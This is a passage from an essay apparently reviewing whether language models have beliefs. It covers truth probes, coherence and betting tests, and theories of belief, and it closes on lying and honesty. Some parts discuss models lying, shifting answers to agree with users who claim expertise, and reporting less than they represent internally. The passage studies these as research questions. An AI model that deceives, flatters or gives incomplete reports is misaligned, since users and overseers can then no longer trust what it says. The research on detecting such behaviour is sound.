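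*Uniformity* requires the same method of decoding to work across subjects. Researchers can test this by training a probe on sentences about cities and applying it to sentences about plants. If a high value meant "true" for cities and "false" for plants, the state would fail, even if it separated truth from falsehood perfectly within each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. Researchers want to decode beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, and they can do so only if a method that works on known cases also works on new ones.

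The last requirement, *use*, is that the model relies on the state as it would rely on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

An example from the same philosophers' earlier work shows how a state could fail the requirement of use. A man makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The reversed forecasts contain accurate information drawn from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his original predictions. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate answers from information that the model uses in some other way.

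Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's conditions of information and use. Her condition of misrepresentation needs no separate test here, since anything that marks sentences as true can also mark false ones as true. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart among her conditions, because a representation of something like grammatical number doesn't have to satisfy the laws of logic or work across every subject.

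### Probes trained on labelled sentences

Researchers built truth probes before anyone had proposed these requirements, and each early probe relied on only one of them. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used accuracy. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects. The statements included "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They ran the statements through Facebook's OPT model and saved activations from several layers. They trained a small neural network on these activations to output a number between 0 and 1 as close as possible to each statement's label. To check that the probe had not just learned about one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

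Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and one additional set of statements. At the last layer, the probes were right about 72 to 97 per cent of the time on subjects left out of their training. But hardly any of the statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to some, producing sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again.

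| Training and test sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on other subjects, tested on original sentences | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Trained on other subjects, tested on negated sentences | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Trained on all subjects and some negations, tested on negated sentences | 52.6% | 56.7% |

The last row is the most damaging. Those probes were trained on the original version of every negated sentence, as well as hundreds of negated sentences on another subject, and still did little better than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 17 per cent. The actual score of 41 per cent suggests that the probe was responding to a mixture of features.

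### A probe trained without labels

Azaria and Mitchell's method needs sentences that people can label correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that uses no labels and relies on a form of coherence instead. They called it contrast-consistent search, or CCS. Researchers write pairs of statements, x⁺ and x⁻, of which exactly one must be true. One way to do this is to answer the same question "Yes" in one statement and "No" in the other. A probe then turns the activation for each statement into a number between 0 and 1, written p(x⁺) and p(x⁻). Training reduces the sum of two errors, averaged over all pairs:

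consistency error = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

confidence error = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The consistency error is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. But a probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence error prevents this, because it is small only when one of the two numbers is close to zero. Some possible outputs show how the errors combine:

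| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency error | Confidence error | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that training pushes the probe towards extreme values even when the model is only slightly more confident in one statement than the other. At best, the probe shows which statement the model accepts, not how confident it is.

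Burns and colleagues often got more than 80 per cent of answers right with this method, and the probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Accuracy ranged from 84.8 per cent for UnifiedQA to 62.1 per cent for GPT-J, the only model tested with the design that current chatbots use.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, with simple sentences and their negations, the probes reached very low errors but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, because training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers can read a probe either way round. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect "not", with an average output of 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. A perfect detector of "not" would have a total error of zero but be right exactly half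 the time on a balanced set.

Burns and colleagues expected this problem and rescaled the two groups of activations separately to hide the grammatical difference, but the rescaling didn't work on these sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better version might work. Their more serious objection would apply even to a method that passed every test with negations.

### Properties that coincide with truth

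Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is already settled, and for those sentences truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include being true and in the style of Wikipedia, being true and commonly believed, being accepted by the scientific community, and being believed by some particular person. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still do very well on the usual tests.

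Coherence doesn't exclude all of them either. For any claim A, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. This holds even if A is the claim that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, and not-A is the claim that it is either false or not commonly believed. The same reasoning works for any other property in place of being commonly believed. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

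Later research gives some evidence for two of these alternatives. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that a probe on components of Mistral-7B could identify what a character in a story believed with over 75 per cent accuracy. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), earlier researchers had found a simple notion of truth in pretrained models, in which truth means agreement with the majority of the training examples. This is close to "widely asserted". The same paper shows that, with enough training, models also acquire a more abstract dimension of truth that doesn't depend on particular vocabulary.

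One can test whether a probe tracks a character's beliefs rather than the truth by having the model play a character who is wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as people whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on the 8,916 answers. Many of the probes failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both came from the same character. A probe could fail this way because it tracked the character's beliefs or because it had never found a representation of truth.

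Fiction raises the same difficulty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five types of statement, including facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, so a probe trained on facts about boiling water also separated "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" from false statements about Frodo. People who know the book don't believe that Frodo existed. The probe seems to respond to whether a statement is correct by the relevant standard, which in fiction is the story. A belief about the real world would need something more to distinguish it from knowledge of a story.

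There is better evidence against the simplest version of "widely asserted". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on single facts about cities and tested them on sentences that joined two unrelated facts, such as the locations of Paris and Dortmund. The probes did well, although hardly anyone can have written those combinations. A state that registered only how often people make a particular statement would not produce this result. The state the probes detect could still register whether a statement follows from things people often say, which is much harder to separate from truth.

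### One direction or several

A linear probe looks for a single direction in the space of possible activations, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. The failure with negations led researchers to ask whether there was more than one such direction. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two (*Truth is Universal*, 2024). One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other gives the right answer for ordinary statements and the reverse for negated ones. Earlier probes had picked up a mixture of the two. A classifier that separated them labelled 94 per cent of simple statements correctly.

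Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these two directions changes from layer to layer. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, a probe trained on ordinary statements ranked nearly all negated statements backwards. By the middle layers, such a probe handled them well. The model seems to first evaluate the statement without the "not" and then apply the negation in later layers. This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used the last layers of their model. Those layers may be more involved in choosing the next token, or the older model may have handled negation worse.

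The direction also depends on the task and the prompt. Poulis and colleagues used sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of that length scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two scored only 0.57. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction that separated true from false was almost at right angles to the direction they had found without it. A person's belief that Paris is in France doesn't change when someone asks about it, but the model may evaluate a statement differently, or less fully, when nothing in the prompt calls for an evaluation.

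Other studies count against strong uniformity. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that models encode the truthfulness of their answers in two ways. When a model has the relevant knowledge, the signal depends mostly on information passing from the question to the answer. When it lacks the knowledge, the signal comes from patterns in the answer itself, and looks less like a belief about the subject than a sign that the answer sounds made up. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth probes get worse under superficial changes to a statement's presentation, which is a failure of coherence as well as uniformity.

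How uniform a representation looks also depends on the method used to decode it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 32 per cent of the time and a more flexible one 88 per cent. The flexible probe scored only 28 per cent when trained on random labels, so it was not computing the answers itself. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count a representation as uniform if a more sophisticated method could decode it across many subjects, even if no single direction could.

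Ying and colleagues argue that both general and specific directions exist. Their probes failed on one kind of falsehood, where a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a probe trained on every kind of statement together did well on all of them. So a probe's failure on a new subject shows only that its training data were too narrow to isolate a general direction, not that there isn't one.

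### Testing all four requirements

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements to language models. They trained linear probes on the main activations at each layer and on the output of single attention heads, the separate units within a layer that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that stayed consistent across topics. The results were especially good for single heads.

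The result on uniformity agrees with Ying and colleagues' finding about training on every kind of statement together, but the two studies are harder to reconcile on use. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one subject made the right answer more likely relative to a wrong one, by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction made it about 7 per cent less likely. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that their questions were all factual, which favoured the specific directions. Still, the result shows that the direction that best meets the uniformity requirement need not be the one the model uses, and a belief-like representation would have to meet all four requirements at once.

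Changing a model's behaviour by altering an internal state also doesn't guarantee that the state works as a belief. Suppose researchers ask a model whether a statement is true, and reversing one of its internal states changes the answer from "True" to "False". The state might mark the statement as true, or it might only prepare the model to output the word "True". *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that probes and interventions generally pick out states tied to answers rather than concepts. The umbrella example is a better test because the altered statement is never the answer, and the model has to combine it with the rain and the person's wish to stay dry.

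Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, and they mention minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever the system is made of. On a minimal version, a belief roughly has to register how things are and guide behaviour accordingly. If that is enough, accuracy and use are the most important requirements, and the evidence for the conclusion is fairly good. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements come in degrees, and people aren't perfectly coherent either, so moderate coherence is not a reason to reject the conclusion.

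More demanding accounts require beliefs to persist and to guide action. Someone who believes that Paris is in France still believes it while asleep, and draws on it years later when booking a train. Most of the experiments concern a mark that appears while a model processes a particular sentence, which is more like a passing judgement than a standing belief. A model's standing beliefs would have to depend on its weights, which stay the same between conversations. Researchers would need to show that the weights produce the same judgement in a wide range of situations and that the model acts on it. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, we can't interpret a system's internal states without evidence about its behaviour. Interpretivists would go further and say that a system could have beliefs even if no probe ever found a uniform mark of truth.

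Much of this research also aims to detect lies, which requires stronger evidence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Whether belief can be studied without reference

The title *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* puns on attention heads and recalls Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". The two claims are compatible. Whether a state is a belief or a supposition could depend on the model's internals, while what the belief is about depends on the history of its words. The models trained on Earth and Twin Earth could represent "Lakes contain water" as true in the same way and still have different beliefs.

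In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein set aside reference and the grounding problem because they are interested in how beliefs track truth and guide action. This matters little for tests of coherence and use. For example, researchers don't need to decide what the words in a sentence refer to in order to check whether a model treats the sentence and its negation as opposites.

Accuracy is different because researchers must decide what a sentence means before they can label it true. The researcher in Boston who tested a model trained on British recipes would mark some of its correct judgements about endive as mistakes. Such cases are rare when the researchers share a language with the people who wrote the training text. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that a model's words mean nothing, the labels would apply only to the researchers' own reading of the sentences. A high score would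 then show a useful correlation, like the one between tree rings and age, rather than true beliefs in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein compare accuracy to the principle of charity, which is to interpret people by assuming they are mostly right about obvious things. Davidson and Lewis used that principle to work out beliefs and meanings together, whereas researchers using a truth probe assume the meanings from the start.

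A theory of content also helps determine what the mark itself represents. A model that marks a popular myth as true has made a mistake if the mark represents truth, but not if it represents that people widely assert something. On a teleosemantic theory, what the mark represents depends on training. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the myth wherever writers repeat it, while training on checked answers penalizes the model for repeating it. Researchers could therefore compare the same model before and after training on checked answers, using myths that it has enough information to reject. If the mark changed from "true" to "false" and the model's advice changed with it, that would be much better evidence of a belief about the world than a high score on the locations of cities.

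## Tests for belief in what models say and do

Researchers use probes to look for belief inside a model, but interpretivists would look at its behaviour, because they hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways best explained by attributing it. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. For interpretivists, beliefs and desires have to be worked out together, because the same action can fit different combinations of them. Someone who opens the fridge might want milk and believe there is some inside, or might want to check whether the light works. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed.

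### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a broader family of views to which interpretivism belongs. Superficialism holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe, and not on the deep structure of the brain or program. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever neurons are responsible. On a purely behavioural version, even a block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like a person who believes this. (No such block is physically possible.)

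Schwitzgebel's own version also counts conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, so a system without any experience would be an in-between case at best. But he expects people to want a word for what such systems have, and suggests "belief*", with an asterisk. A language model has a belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks about P.
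- It often outputs P when P is relevant to another topic.
- It rarely denies P or claims not to know.
- It draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing.
- These dispositions are stable unless it receives evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded cobalt, which is correct. He judged that the models of the time didn't meet the conditions for belief in general, but probably did for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France.

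These conditions assume that we already know what a model's output means. Interpretivists interpret behaviour in its surroundings, so they can use facts about the environment to settle what the outputs of the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth mean. The network whose weights arose by chance is a harder case, because it seems to have the same beliefs* as its trained twin, although Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that its states represent anything. Schwitzgebel says that a system's history matters only if the system needs that history to have the right dispositions.

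Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the question of whether models' beliefs are real by defining a new term. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers does not offer the definition as a theory of belief. A programmer can then say that a coding agent quasi-believes it is writing for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without deciding whether the agent really believes it.

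The term may apply too widely. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model seems to be more than one of degree. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, makes a similar complaint about interpretivism. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots gives us some reason to think they have them, though not to think they are conscious. An interpretivist can answer the ELIZA example by asking how much the attribution explains. ELIZA follows a short script, and attributing a desire to it explains nothing more to anyone who has read that script. Nobody has a script that short for a large network, so the attribution could be very useful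 there if it leads to correct predictions.

### The objection that models only predict words

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns against this way of talking. He imagines that Alice asks both her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is to the south of Rwanda, and both say Burundi. Bob knows that a person asked him, wants to inform her, and could check a map. According to Shanahan, the model inside the chatbot is really answering a different question, about which words are likely to come next in human text. Predicting the next word in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is not the same as knowing geography. A model can also predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that anyone could know.

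The usual reply is that a training goal doesn't determine how a network meets it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a network that learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. At first it memorized the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. With more training, it learned a general method and discarded what it had memorized. The goal was the same throughout, so nobody could have inferred the network's method from the goal alone.

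Shanahan anticipated this reply. He accepts that training may produce complicated mechanisms, but says they can't be sensitive to truth because a bare model has nothing outside text to measure its words against. The success of truth probes on new sentences counts against this if being sensitive to truth only means responding differently to true and false sentences. If it means being able to check whether a sentence is true, Shanahan is right about a bare model. But a coding agent that runs its program, finds an error and corrects it is checking its output against something other than what people have written. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the system built around it. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, although he denies that a simple question-answering system does.

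### Representations without stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that, on the main philosophical theories of representation, models have internal states that represent the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act.

They argue that producing only text doesn't rule out such dispositions, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers as the proposer after it had played the other role. Coding agents are even better evidence, because they divide a task into steps, test their work and revise the plan when something fails.

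Goldstein and Levinstein point out that agents get their goals from users' instructions and start each session without memories of earlier ones. An agent's apparent goals might also be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training and different prompts. The point about instructions seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from other people and still have beliefs about how to achieve them.

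Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to explain its behaviour by a single set of beliefs. One possible reply is that every session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves that goal. On the second reply, inconsistent answers are evidence of lying rather than a lack of belief. This reply would need independent support, because otherwise it could explain away any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is open and that researchers should measure how stable models' behaviour is.

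### An update worked by hand

One way to measure it is to ask a model for several probabilities and check whether they fit together. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 0.3 probability of having diabetes. It also says that a certain test result has a probability of 0.8 if the patient has diabetes and 0.2 if not. The result then comes in. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of diabetes should be

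(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

If the model gives 0.45, its estimate has moved in the right direction but less than half as far as its other answers require. This doesn't show which answer is wrong. 0.45 would have been right if the first probability had been about 0.17, or if the result had a probability of 0.42 in people without diabetes.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked for a one-letter answer about diabetes, and calculated the model's probability from the scores it gave the possible letters. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. The average gap between a model's second probability and the one that Bayes' rule required was as high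 as 30 per cent. The average squared gap, which gives more weight to large errors, ranged from 0.06 for a small Llama model to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they describe as mismatches of about 24 and 50 per cent.

The difficulty of the intermediate questions might explain some of this, since few doctors could say how probable a particular set of measurements is in a person without diabetes. But Pal and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the actual diagnoses, which doesn't depend on the intermediate questions. Every model except GPT-4o gave less accurate answers once it had the extra measurements.

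### Bets and diagnoses

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They asked each model how likely an event was, then gave it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that states a probability of 0.45 when the market's is 0.5 should bet against the event. No model bet consistently with its stated probability more than 79 per cent of the time in any condition, and in many conditions the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time.

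Most of the models could bet correctly on simple events like a coin toss, so they generally understood the task. A change of mind on seeing the market's figure doesn't fully explain their bets, because someone who moves from 0.45 part of the way towards 0.5 should still bet against the event. The bets also weren't random, because the models mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the rule for valuing winnings. An interpretivist could therefore say that the bets expressed the models' beliefs and the stated probabilities didn't. In the diabetes example, if a model gave 0.45 as its last answer but bet on diabetes at a price of 0.5, the bet would contradict that answer but agree with the 0.63 that its other answers imply.

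*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of mismatch without assuming anything about the model's preferences. The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout the details of patients in four medical tasks, such as detecting heart disease. In one conversation the model stated the probability that the patient was ill, and in another it diagnosed the patient or declined to. If the model acts on its stated probability, then learning whether the patient was really ill should not help someone who already knows that probability to predict the decision. If it does help, the decision must have used information about the illness that the stated probability left out.

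All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test, counting GPT-5 separately at each of two levels of reasoning. Some failed by much more than others. Learning the true condition improved predictions of the decision by less than 1 per cent in some combinations and by more than 20 per cent in one. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed a simpler test in every task, since a higher stated probability of the illness never made it significantly less inclined to diagnose it.

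Yamin and colleagues point out that such tests can rule out a stated probability as the belief behind a decision, but can't confirm that it is. A system that chose its actions and probabilities at random would pass the test about patients' true condition, because its decisions would use no information about patients.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

Most of these failures involve models that are now old. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, up to GPT-5.6 Terra, using a method close to the interpretivist's definition of belief. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment will turn out. For each case, they asked the model for 16 separate outputs, including a probability,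 ratings and 13 decisions. They then used some of the outputs to estimate a single number between 0 and 1 for the case, and used that number to predict the other outputs.

This worked well for the most capable models. The number ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two numbers instead of one gave no detectable improvement. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other outputs combined, but in weak models it had much less.

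Smolin and Wilder also described the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone who only cares about the expected result should choose the same way in all three cases. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet, but the strongest models mostly didn't. This is the closest to a repeat of Pal and colleagues' betting test, though it involved no market price.

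*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested seven models from late 2026 on a different rule. Suppose a model is shown a news source's record and gives a 0.6 probability that the source is careful. It also gives a report a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its overall probability that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

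Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which remained when Potash reworded the questions. These inconsistencies were roughly 7 to 9 points for probabilities near one half. In every model, the less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. The problem has therefore become small in the best models, but it remains in the cheaper ones that many people use.

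Reasoning before answering explains part of the improvement. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented fictional proteins and gave models all the probabilities they needed to identify the proteins from experiments. The models updated badly without reasoning but came close to the exact answer with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle problems with no exact formula by writing and running a simulation. Pal and colleagues' one-letter answers may therefore have tested the models under the conditions where they perform worst. But more reasoning isn't always better. In Potash's experiment, DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 40 times as much reasoning per answer as GPT-6.1 Sol and was less consistent.

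A model can also be right about as often as its confidence suggests and still be incoherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31 per cent of the time, even when standard measures of confidence looked good. Solving problems coherently also isn't quite the same as having coherent beliefs. All seven models did well on Potash's simplest questions, which stated every number and only required a calculation, but this could show skill at arithmetic more than a settled view.

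*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests how settled a model's view is by asking it the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and showing it its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so on average they shouldn't shift its probabilities. At first they did, but after enough repetitions the probabilities settled. They settled sooner when the model was given some answers to start with. The model may gradually work out what it believes, or it may be increasingly influenced by the pattern of its own previous answers, in which case the settled probabilities would be little evidence of what it believed at the start.

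### The network, the persona and the conversation

Two answers count as contradictory beliefs only if the same believer holds both. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring above various levels with critics. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. Within one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for a Gemma model.

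The models had incoherent beliefs if the believer is the network, but if each conversation is a separate believer, the conversations mostly just disagreed with each other. Filbry and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, on which nothing carries a shared view from one conversation to the next. But a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones fit them. Potash's best models agreed across conversations without seeing their earlier answers, although his prompts, unlike the film question, supplied the evidence.

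Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much of a model's views comes from the network and how much from the individual conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had produced, but answers given after one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another. The network therefore produces similar views across conversations, though they can develop differently in each one.

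Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the network or a particular computer. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even though many machines around the world run it. A persona is another candidate for what we talk to. In later work, Shanahan describes models as role-playing a range of characters at once. If beliefs belong to characters, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and then a doctor hasn't contradicted itself.

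Yamin and colleagues found some evidence that instructions about how to think matter more than the task. Telling models to reason in a Bayesian way typically shifted their stated probabilities by 0.19, compared with 0.12 for changing only the scoring rule they were given. Researchers need to choose a candidate believer before they run a test, because otherwise they can excuse any contradiction by assigning its two halves to different believers.

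### When behaviour and internal states disagree

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal representation with the right causal role. They and the interpretivists would agree about many cases. For example, if a probe finds an internal marker for false statements that never affects what the model does, neither side should call it a belief. The marker would also fail Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation.

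Representationalists and interpretivists disagree when an internal state affects only some of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model has a state that marks a medicine as unsafe, and it leaves the medicine out of treatment plans but recommends it to anyone who asks. A representationalist could say that the model believes the medicine is unsafe and that something else controls its answers to users. An interpretivist would have to find the beliefs and goals that best explain both kinds of behaviour, and Schwitzgebel might call it an in-between case. The two views could also disagree if one number predicted all of a model's decisions but no probe could find a corresponding state. An interpretivist could still attribute a belief, while a representationalist would want to know what produced the pattern.

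Researchers have begun to compare the beliefs models report when asked with those estimated by probing their internal representations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has models play a card game, uses both methods to estimate their beliefs about an opponent's hidden card, and checks each set of beliefs against Bayes' rule. Beliefs estimated with a probe aren't necessarily more coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence among probabilities derived from probes, and treats them as estimates of how strongly a model's representations support a claim, not as direct readings of its confidence. It also distinguishes the strength of a belief from how easily new information would change it, which can't be measured from a single reading.

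Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. Researchers can still use behaviour to decide what to look for inside the model. If a patient's true condition helps predict a model's diagnosis even after we account for the probability it stated, the model must have picked up something about the patient that it didn't report, and researchers can search its activations for that information.

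## What counts as an honest or a lying model

If a model's diagnosis draws on information that its stated probability leaves out, its report is incomplete, but that alone doesn't make it a lie. On the ordinary definition, a liar asserts something whose content they believe is false, usually wanting the hearer to believe it.

The content of a lie doesn't have to be false. Someone who believes a bridge is open but tells a friend it is closed has lied, even if the bridge closed an hour ago. Some liars also don't hope to convince anyone. If a student tells the dean "I didn't cheat" after both have watched a recording of the student copying, most people would still call that a lie.

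Suppose a coding assistant tells a user that a program has no security flaws when it has one. Each part of the definition raises a different dispute about whether the assistant lied.

The dispute about *content* is the dispute over reference. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's words mean nothing, the assistant has said nothing that could be false. Invented names raise a problem even for people who think Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong, because a sentence about something that doesn't exist may not be false either. anotherpanacea discusses "Matter of Bourguignon", a nonexistent court case that a model produced and a lawyer called Lee then cited in a brief. Bertrand Russell's treatment of descriptions suggests how a sentence about what the case decided could be false even though the name refers to no case. If the sentence amounts to the claim that there is such a case and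 that it decided a certain point, it is false because there is no such case.

The dispute about *belief* is over whether the assistant has any internal state or stable pattern of behaviour that counts as thinking the program is flawed. The similar dispute about *intention* is over what the assistant's output is for.

On one common view, to assert something is to take responsibility for its being true. anotherpanacea points out that Lee was answerable for the citation because lawyers have a duty to retrieve and read an opinion before relying on it, and can be disbarred if they don't. A language model isn't in that position. But someone can lie in an anonymous letter even if nobody can ever make them answer for it, so assertion can't require the possibility of punishment. It may be enough that others are entitled to hold the speaker to what was said. Users do this with chatbots in a small way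 when they point out a contradiction and ask for a correction.

The table below takes the assistant's false statement and removes one ingredient at a time, leaving the others in place.

| What is missing | Is the output false? | Is it a lie? | Can it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words have no reference of their own | Only as readers interpret it | No, because it has no content to disbelieve | Yes, if readers come to trust the program |
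| The model has no beliefs | Yes | No, but it isn't honest either | Yes |
| The model cannot assert anything | Yes, as a sentence | No, even if the model represents it as false | Yes, if readers take it for an assertion |

### Truthfulness, honesty and non-deception

Someone who wants to regulate what models say can avoid most of these disputes by requiring truthfulness, as Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* (2021). A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Since no system can avoid every mistake, the paper suggests a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are too likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognized as such. An evaluator can apply most of this standard by checking outputs against the facts. The standard requires only that outputs be true or false as readers understand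 them, so even someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument could adopt it.

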